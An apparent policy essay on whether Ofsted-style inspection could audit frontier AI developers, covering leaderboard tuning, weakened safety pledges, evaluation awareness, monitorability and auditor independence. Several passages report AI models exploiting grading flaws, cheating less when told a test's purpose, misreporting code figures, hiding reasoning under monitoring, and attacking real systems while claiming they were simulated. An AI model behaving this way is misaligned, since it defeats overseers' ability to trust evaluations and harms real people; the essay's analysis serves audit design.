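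## Do AI developers and their models already perform for the test?

In a school, the same staff prepare for an inspection and are watched during it. In an AI evaluation, the company prepares and the model is tested. The company decides which version of the model to submit, how to train it beforehand and which results to publish. Both these choices and the model's behaviour during the test can make a result look better than the model's everyday behaviour would justify. The company's motives are easy to guess, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has any.

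### Tuning for a leaderboard

In the best-known case of a company preparing for a public test, Meta entered a specially tuned model in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and voted for the better answer. The site's operator used the votes to rank the models, and developers liked to advertise their positions. In April 2025 Meta announced a score for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, that put it in second place. But the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the operator added the version that the public could download, it ranked outside the top 30. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its announcement, but the operator said Meta should have been clearer and promised to update the rules.

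Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the results it liked. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a rival developer, and the leaderboard's operator disputed many of their conclusions.

Picking the best of many results raises a score even if nobody improves the model. If all 27 variants were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the variants' true level. That advantage fades as new votes come in. If the variants differ in style and voters prefer one of them, the gain lasts, but it may be unrelated to accuracy or safety.

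Meta clearly wanted a high score, but it may not have meant to mislead anyone, since it disclosed the tuning. An auditor would still need to check that the version it tests is the one people will use.

Since then, models have become able to exploit weak tests by themselves. Many evaluations now give a model a long task and software tools, and a program grades the result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a coding task with known grading flaws, and the model exploited them without Anthropic needing to tune it for that task.

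### Choosing what to publish

A company can also run honest tests and publish only the flattering results. Outsiders can rarely prove this because they seldom see what the company left out, but they can sometimes spot a gap in what it published.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found one in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's investigators had looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts they linked such signs to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's complaint is that the card gives little or no indication of how those choices changed, or by how much. Readers know that the audit results may be distorted, but not in which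 direction.

This doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding anything. A company determined to look good could have left out the 43% as well.

Companies can also influence what outside reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the non-profit evaluator METR, state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but no conclusions after receiving Anthropic's comments. That is reassuring about this review, but if companies hold a veto, the public sees only the reviews they allow and can't tell whether there were others. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic.

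### Rewriting the standard

Unlike a school inspected against Ofsted's attendance standard, an AI developer that expects to miss a standard in its own safety framework can replace it with an easier one, and several have.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its framework.

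The companies changed these documents deliberately, but their motives are uncertain. A developer might want to make fewer firm promises before the law makes them binding. It might also believe that if it paused alone, a less careful rival would overtake it. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. They would do so only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause.

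An Illinois auditor in 2028 will check the promises in a company's framework as it then stands. A company that has dropped its pledge to pause, whatever its motive, can therefore pass the audit without being any more willing to pause.

### Training a model on the test

Anthropic has tested what happens when a developer trains a model on examples that resemble a safety test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with fictional scenarios in which a model could pursue its goal by doing something wrong. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, acted wrongly in 22% of cases on average.

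The researchers first generated about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, and trained it on them. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then made new examples in which the model also discussed its ethical reasons for refusing. Training on these cut the rate to about 3%, and training on almost three times as much of this material cut it to about 1%.

After training on test-like scenarios, the problem looked almost solved on those tests, but misbehaviour had not fallen in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of faults. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

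Something similar had already happened with a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this type, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. An auditor who used only the blackmail test would have given it top marks, even though it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

Another type of training carried over better. It used examples in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the model doesn't face the dilemma itself. This training worked as well on the original tests as the best test-like training, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the lowest overall misbehaviour score in the broader audit among the models compared.

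Claude improved the advice by rewriting each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later stage of training, which matters because developers keep training a model after teaching it how to behave.

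Training on the test resembles narrowing in schools but does different damage. A school that adds mathematics lessons has less time for music, so its untested work may get worse, as the multitask model predicts. In Anthropic's experiment, behaviour outside the test mostly did not improve, and the test lost value because the researchers could no longer infer much about behaviour in other situations from a good score. Their separate audits served the same purpose as Hussain's follow-up of pupils to age 14, which checked whether a gain lasted beyond the exam that had prompted it.

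Anthropic ran these experiments mainly on its small and mid-sized models, and other companies' training may work differently. The researchers also tried many sets of training data and looked for those that scored well on the blackmail and sabotage tests, so these tests influenced even the choice to train on principles. The better result in the broader audit suggests that this did little harm, but that audit also covers a limited list of faults.

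Anthropic tried to correct a fault, found that the obvious method improved the score more than it fixed the fault itself, and published the result. Nothing here suggests that it meant to fool an evaluator. A developer under more pressure to pass an audit might stop once the score looked good, and might believe that it had solved the problem.

### A penalty for writing things down

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the reasoning could look better while the model took at least as many shortcuts as before.

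Optimisation alone could produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 7 points for doing a task properly and 10 for taking a shortcut that the grader doesn't notice. If it mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, it loses 5 points.

| What the model does | Points for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task properly | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
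| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the model would more often take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything or understanding that anyone reads its reasoning. Similarly, if a head reprimanded staff for every incident they recorded, staff would soon record fewer incidents, even if pupils' behaviour hadn't improved.

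### Do models know when they are in a test?

Test recognition is a model's ability to tell that someone is evaluating it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within months. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote while working through one scenario that the scenario was probably fictional.

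The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which described its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

That number measures how often the model considers whether it is in a test, and the model may not conclude that it is. Whether it can tell tests from real work also depends on how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it wondered about a test in 90% of real tasks, the suspicion would be nearly useless. If it did so in only 5%, it would be about 19 times more likely to suspect a test during a test than during real work. Even a model that recognised every test could behave the same way in tests as in real work.

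The institute's other findings matter more to anyone hoping to audit a model by reading its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes at most.

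Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, but the institute has no figures for how often they do this in normal use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. Their behaviour changed under observation, but this isn't evidence that they were hiding misconduct.

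### Does test recognition change behaviour?

Models sometimes change their behaviour for a test, and how they change it seems to depend on the purpose they infer for the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a school that performs for inspectors would do better during the inspection.

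Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring had a large effect, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the evaluation's purpose. A model may therefore fail a safety test partly because it thinks the test is measuring something else.

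peralice's experiment, which took only a couple of days, seems at first to contradict this. In a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

The two results may be compatible, because peralice's line revealed not only that it was a test but also what the test was measuring. If so, hiding a test's purpose could matter more than hiding that it is a test. But the experiment used only one cheating task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

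Anthropic has tried a more direct method that doesn't involve telling the model anything. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a system card describing how researchers damped a pattern inside a Claude model associated with recognising tests. The model then mentioned being in a test less often, and its misbehaviour rose moderately. Damping random patterns had a much smaller effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that test recognition had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But damping other patterns linked to test recognition also had little effect, so the size of the distortion is uncertain.

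In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) likewise write that models' recognition that they are being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, a model could look safer by doing badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

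The best way to find out how a model behaves outside tests is to look at real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI approximates this by having a new model continue past user conversations, with identifying details removed. The requests are ordinary, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this evidence, because users' conversations are private. This makes it difficult for an outsider to check Hsu and Arnesen's reassuring finding that models do better in real use.

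### Real targets that a model took for a test

A model can also mistake something real for part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

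A separate incident during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July 2026 is harder to blame on the instructions. Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and questioned the model about it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its arguments were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things, though less prominently.

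A sincere mistake about being in a test therefore can't fully explain the attacks. The model may have been rationalising, or its written reasoning may have had little to do with what it did. Either would make that reasoning poor evidence of intent, though neither proves that the model meant to deceive anyone. It is also hard to infer intent from peralice's finding that Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A head teacher who did this with attendance figures would be guilty of misrepresentation, but training that rewards convincing answers could lead a model to make the same false statement without any plan to mislead.

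Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models were trained better or recognized that they were being tested. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, since the models would do well in either case.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. But Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that models may fail more often in tests than in real use. An auditor could reasonably accept both points, and investigate every serious failure without assuming that it happens as often outside the test. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has worked out what the auditor is measuring.

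## Where do schools and AI developers differ in ways that matter for inspection?

One reason for caution about copying Ofsted is that AI models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which has no close equivalent in schools. There are also few AI developers, they change quickly, and their worst failures could hurt people who never chose their products. Other differences help the auditor, because AI companies can keep records and repeat tests in ways that schools can't.

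### Too few developers and too few disasters

England has 21,965 state-funded schools, according to Ofsted's *Main findings* (2026). Pupils take exams every year, so researchers could compare thousands of old grades with later results, and they found that the grades predicted little. Grades for frontier AI developers would be harder to test this way, because there are only about ten developers and the outcomes that matter most are rare.

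If each of nine developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of five years without one would be 0.99⁴⁵, or about 64%. A clean record would be the most likely result, despite a 36% chance of catastrophe. If the yearly risk were 5% per developer, the chance of five clean years would still be about 10%. Developers also copy each other's methods, so their failures may coincide, which would make a clean record even more likely.

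Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence about whether the grades were right. If four developers had good grades and a 0.5% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe, and five had poor grades and a 1.4% risk, the first catastrophe would come from a poorly graded developer about 78% of the time. If the grades were worthless and all nine developers had the same 1% risk, that figure would be about 56%.

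An AI inspectorate couldn't use catastrophes to check whether its grades were accurate, so it would have to defend the grades by the quality of its evidence. It would also have few comparable companies to measure each developer against, whereas Ofsted can compare a school with others in similar circumstances.

### Could near misses stand in?

Near misses in aviation and nuclear power are often early signs of an eventual failure, and Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI. The table continues the invented example, with near misses assumed to be 100 times as common as catastrophes.

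| Expected events in five years | Four developers with good grades | Five developers with poor grades |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes, if grades reflect risk | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Catastrophes, if grades are worthless | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Near misses, if grades reflect risk | 10 | 35 |
| Near misses, if grades are worthless | 20 | 25 |

Counting near misses could show within five years whether the grades were informative, because chance would rarely produce a split of 10 to 35 when the expected split was 20 to 25. This works only if companies count near misses honestly and if near misses have the same causes as catastrophes.

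AI incidents are difficult to count accurately. European law requires developers to report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to their AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that this link is hard to establish for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using other software. The model, the software and the settings may come from different companies, each with part of the evidence. A developer that searches its records carefully, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real organisations, will also find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so grades based on the count would make the careful developer look worse.

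Some evidence suggests that recorded incidents involve relevant kinds of failure. Brundage and colleagues checked the latest 300 entries in the public AI Incident Database and found that their four risk categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. But a company could prevent most everyday chatbot failures and still protect its models badly against theft. Near misses are most informative when they closely resemble the disaster, as when a thief gets into the company's network but fails to copy the model. Such near misses could be a useful check on a company's security grade, but a poor check on its overall grade.

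### A grade can expire before anyone reads it

Ofsted publishes a report card about seven weeks after the inspection. This delay matters little for schools, which change over years, but an AI developer could replace the model that the auditors tested before the report is published.

A developer's governance and safety culture change more slowly than its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing both once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover the model's behaviour and settings, which can change from day to day. Experts haven't yet agreed how large a change should invalidate an earlier finding.

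Periodic visits like Ofsted's could work for inspecting a developer's management, if they happened far more often than every four years, but they are much less suitable for inspecting its models. A single grade covering both would go out of date as quickly as the models did.

### The worst failure matters more than the average

A school with one weak mathematics teacher can still be a good school, and inspectors can get a reasonable idea of its usual work by following about six pupils. At an AI developer, one failure could outweigh everything the company does well. Brundage and colleagues give the examples of someone switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

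Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but dangerous flaws. If one of a company's 200 internal systems had such a flaw and an auditor tested 20 at random, the auditor would have only a 10% chance of testing the dangerous one. The auditor would need to concentrate on the riskiest systems and have some assurance that the company had listed them all.

Ofsted's safeguarding judgement is the part of its model that best fits AI developers, because good teaching can't make up for a failure to protect children. An average of several grades, as in the AI Safety Index, is the worst fit. But safeguarding inspectors can miss a well-hidden problem, so a pass from an AI auditor wouldn't prove that a company was safe.

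Developers' products can also do harm far from their offices. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) notes that Anthropic came top of the index in July 2026 even though reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike that killed about 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but that even its use in such a strike wouldn't cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. If a developer doesn't know what its customers do with its system, auditors who examine only the developer may not find out either.

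### Who would act on a developer's grade?

Parents can use a grade to choose a school for their own child, but people can't avoid the risk of an AI catastrophe by choosing a different chatbot. To reduce that risk, a grade would have to influence someone with power over the developer.

**Customers.** Businesses that buy AI are in the position most similar to that of parents. Brundage and colleagues point out that standard audit reports helped cloud computing spread because they spared each buyer from investigating the provider. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI buyers need to know who assessed a product and what the assessment left out. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but the advice is sensible. The AICPA, an American professional body for accountants, and the AI Underwriting Company, a private start-up, have a new offering that combines an established audit of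 a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Business customers may already have encouraged some developers to be more open. But these customers care most about failures that would hurt them, such as leaked data, and have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, may not be trying to sell much, so customers have little influence over them.

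Insurers could charge audited companies less, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard for doing so. But many insurers now seem to want less exposure to AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in three standard clauses that exclude AI risks from business policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build a market for AI insurance.

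Even a healthy insurance market might do little about the largest risks. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warned potential shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. An insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times that limit or a hundred times. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help more with everyday failures than with the deeply uncertain risks of building frontier models.

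**Investors.** An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls misbehaving models a real investment risk because they could lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. But Anthropic's planned share sale attracted strong interest despite safety fears (Lim (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*).

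Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes how a non-profit research group joined a public statement attacking Anthropic's reputation for safety on 18 November, shortly before the sale. Ten days later, Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company. Investors will apparently accept a lot of criticism when they expect large profits. They might take a failed audit more seriously than a campaign statement, particularly if it could stop the company from selling a product.

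AI developers compete for skilled staff, so a poor grade could hurt them if it made recruitment harder. There is little evidence that it would. Many AI experts own shares in the companies that auditors would examine, which gives them a reason to stay and to hope for a good grade. But a poor grade could make a company worse if it led the most safety-minded staff to leave, just as a poorly graded school can struggle to improve when teachers leave.

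The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that the United States will act, and that a government can impose costs a developer can't ignore. No published grade led to those controls. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research. OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions in revenue.

A government could also refuse to buy from unaudited developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend this especially for health and defence, though it wouldn't affect a company that doesn't sell to governments.

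Governments therefore look like the most promising users of an audit's findings. Officials can read a long confidential report, so they need a simple grade less than parents do. For AI, there is a stronger case for copying Ofsted's inspections than its report cards.

### Borders and secrets

A school in England can't move its records beyond Ofsted's reach, but an AI developer may have its staff, computers and customers in different countries. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that national authorities in the EU can enter business premises and inspect without notice. The European Commission's AI Office has similar powers over developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it depends on national authorities to use force if a company refuses to cooperate. To inspect offices in California, it would have to rely on the threat of fines or exclusion from the European market. An inspectorate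 with Ofsted's powers would need the cooperation of a foreign developer's home country, or a market too valuable for the developer to leave.

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to public reports on AI developers than to reports on schools. Ofsted can reveal that a school teaches reading badly without making the problem worse, but a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that the UK AI Security Institute can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. They also stress that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

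The information that would reassure outsiders about an AI developer is often what the developer most needs to protect, a problem arms control specialists call the transparency-security trade-off. Developers also have trade secrets, and may worry that an auditor who works for several companies will pass ideas between them. The public would therefore have to take more on trust from an AI auditor than from Ofsted, so the auditor's independence would matter more.

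### Why auditors are hard to find

Ofsted can recruit inspectors from thousands of schools. An AI inspectorate would have to compete for a much smaller group of specialists, often against the companies it inspects. *Regulating AI Agents* compares yearly base pay for technical staff:

| Employer | Base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000 to 109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126,000 to 175,000 |
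| METR | 200,000 to 340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000 to 422,000, with some roles above 724,000 |

The jobs aren't identical, and the companies' figures come partly from pay that staff reported to websites. Company staff can also receive shares, which would widen the gap. The AI Office also recruits slowly under the Commission's rules. It reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and economists, but only some of the 125 enforced the rules on AI models.

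Private auditors appear more numerous. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government study that found 524 firms selling AI assurance, including 84 specialists. But in a 2022 survey of people who said they worked in the field, only 37% had taken part in an audit. The six companies that signed the White House accord may have to compete for experienced auditors, since each has promised to hire an auditor by 31 December (Stan).

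Experts with no stake in the result are also hard to find. Brundage and colleagues think excluding everyone with shares in a frontier developer could leave too few auditors. They would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require other team members to declare theirs.

Fees can compromise auditors too. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. If one firm audited all nine developers for equal fees and had no other work, each would provide 11% of its income. If three firms audited three developers each, that share would rise to 33%. A publicly funded inspectorate would avoid this dependence, which is a good reason to copy how England funds school inspection. However, the public bodies in the table offer the lowest pay, so the inspectorate could lack some of the expertise it needs.

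### What is easier to inspect at an AI developer?

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than schools, so inspectors could stay on site at each one. Ofsted's two-day visit covers about 2 of the 760 school days in a typical four-year gap between inspections. American regulators already keep staff inside nuclear power plants and the largest banks, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work the same way.

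If the most demanding kind of audit cost $5 million a year per company, auditing nine developers would cost $45 million a year. Even for the smallest company that the Illinois audit rules cover, $5 million would be about 1% of revenue. Finding enough auditors would be harder than finding the money. A team of five at each developer would require 45 auditors, 50% more than METR's reported staff of 30.

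An AI company can also keep more complete records than a school. It can log what a model did last Tuesday and which safeguards were on, whereas a school inspector can't go back and watch that day's lessons. An auditor could then choose a past date at random, so the company couldn't prepare for the inspection the way a school can by sending difficult pupils on an outdoor trip. This depends on the logs being complete, though, and the company controls them. Users' privacy would also limit what auditors could read.

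Tests of AI models are much easier to repeat than lesson observations. Ofsted's paired inspectors had to visit each school on the same day, but two AI auditors could test identical copies of a model months apart and repeat their tests thousands of times. Disagreements between auditors about a model should therefore be easier to find and resolve. But if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result, repeating the test will only measure that altered behaviour more precisely. Auditors also cannot test a developer's management this way, so they would still have to judge it from documents and interviews, much as Ofsted judges a school's.

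## What inspection design would be hardest to game?

A developer that wants a better audit result than it deserves could pick a lenient auditor, win over the auditor it gets, prepare only for the tests, or hide evidence. Each tactic needs a different countermeasure. Two of the best experiments on such measures involved polluting factories in India and junior officials in China, so applying their findings to AI developers takes some judgement.

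### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although the state recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could decertify auditors that filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) on average, which for most of them was less than a proper audit would have cost. Many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

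Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
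- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new rules, the rate fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

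The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The experiment also had two advantages that an AI audit may lack. The regulator could close a plant, and a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe. A second team could repeat an AI auditor's model tests just as easily, but it would have more trouble checking the auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture.

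For frontier AI, a levy on developers would pay for audits, and a public body would assign auditors at random, set their fees and repeat some of their tests. Ofsted already chooses and pays its inspectors, so schools can't choose their own. The main objection is that random assignment needs several qualified auditors. If only three firms are qualified and two have recently worked for the developer, only one is left and the choice can't be random.

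### Would a licence be enough?

Most American proposals let the developer choose its auditor, as the Illinois law does. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since put forward a revised version without him. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the July bill's requirements depend on the developer's size.

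Under the July text, a large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the company keeps its promises.

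A verification organisation would have advantages over an ordinary hired auditor. Officials would approve its methods and check its independence from the AI industry before licensing it. At least every six months, it would report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment to confirm earlier findings, which is the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings.

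But the developer would still choose among the licensed organisations and could pick the most lenient. Gujarat's auditors also needed a certificate and could lose it, but 29% of their audits still contained a false pass. Licensing therefore looks like weak protection without random assignment or routine re-checks.

Under the bill, an organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. A cautious organisation might therefore list every weakness it could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

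Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rules out a bonus for a good report, but an evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer, because it would want to be hired again.

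Governments could avoid the problem by doing the assessments themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a market of private assessors would have to start from nothing. It suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. But the government would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, usually on lower pay.

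The institute also identifies a weakness in a proposal for compulsory government tests before release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so it could exploit the rule by answering their questions slowly. One remedy would be to count the time allowed only from when the testers have everything they asked for.

### Would it help to hide who is judging?

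An independent auditor may still be swayed by charm, or have known preferences that a company can cater to. VoxDev's *Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance* (2022), a summary by the researchers, describes an experiment on this problem with 3,700 graduates in two Chinese provinces. The graduates worked on two-year contracts in rural township governments and could win permanent jobs if their evaluations were good.

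Each graduate worked under two leaders, one from the Communist Party and one from the local administration, and either could assign tasks. The researchers randomly chose which leader's evaluation would count. They told some graduates the choice at the start of the year and didn't tell the others until the end. The leaders didn't know until it was time to evaluate.

| Outcome | Graduate knew who would judge | Graduate didn't know |
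|---|---|---|
| How much higher the evaluator scored the graduate than the other leader did (7-point scale) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Colleagues' rating of the graduate's work (7-point scale) | 5.12 | 5.34 |

When the graduates knew which leader would judge them, that leader gave them higher scores than the other leader did. Since the judge was chosen at random, the likely explanation is that the graduates tried to win over that leader through flattery, favours or extra effort on the tasks the leader cared about most.

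The gap almost vanished when the graduates didn't know. That could just mean they flattered both leaders equally, so the second row is better evidence that secrecy helped. These graduates also earned 2.4% more per month, partly because they worked more overtime and night shifts.

An AI regulator could send two auditors to a developer and draw lots at the end to decide whose grades count. Alternatively, one team could collect the evidence and another, unknown to the company, could grade it. Either design would cost more than using a single team, and would do little to prevent tactics that work on any auditor, such as hiding a bad test result.

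The company could fairly object that it can't challenge a conflict of interest without knowing who the auditor is. Letting it see the full list of possible auditors beforehand and object to names on it would mostly solve this. It is harder to tell whether the result applies to companies, because the graduates were individuals competing for jobs and had a strong reason to please one particular boss.

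### Should developers know what the auditor will test?

Honest staff can learn what to do from a public standard, but anyone can also use it to work out what they can neglect. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this trade-off in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006).

In Lazear's model, the police can patrol only part of a road. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep it secret, drivers either slow down everywhere or speed everywhere, depending on whether the expected fine outweighs the benefit of speeding. He reasoned that exams work similarly. When the questions are announced, pupils who would otherwise have studied the whole subject study less of it, but pupils who find studying very hard have a reason to learn something.

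In a made-up example, a safety standard has 100 requirements, each costing a developer $1 million to meet. The auditor has time to test 20 and fines the developer for each failure. If a developer that cares only about money knows which 20 will be tested, it will ignore the other 80 and meet those 20 only if the fine is above $1 million. If it doesn't know, each requirement has a 20% chance of being tested, so meeting it saves money only if the fine is above $5 million. The table shows how many requirements the developer would meet.

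| Fine per failure | All 20 tests announced | All 20 tests secret | 5 announced, 15 secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 20 | 0 | 5 |
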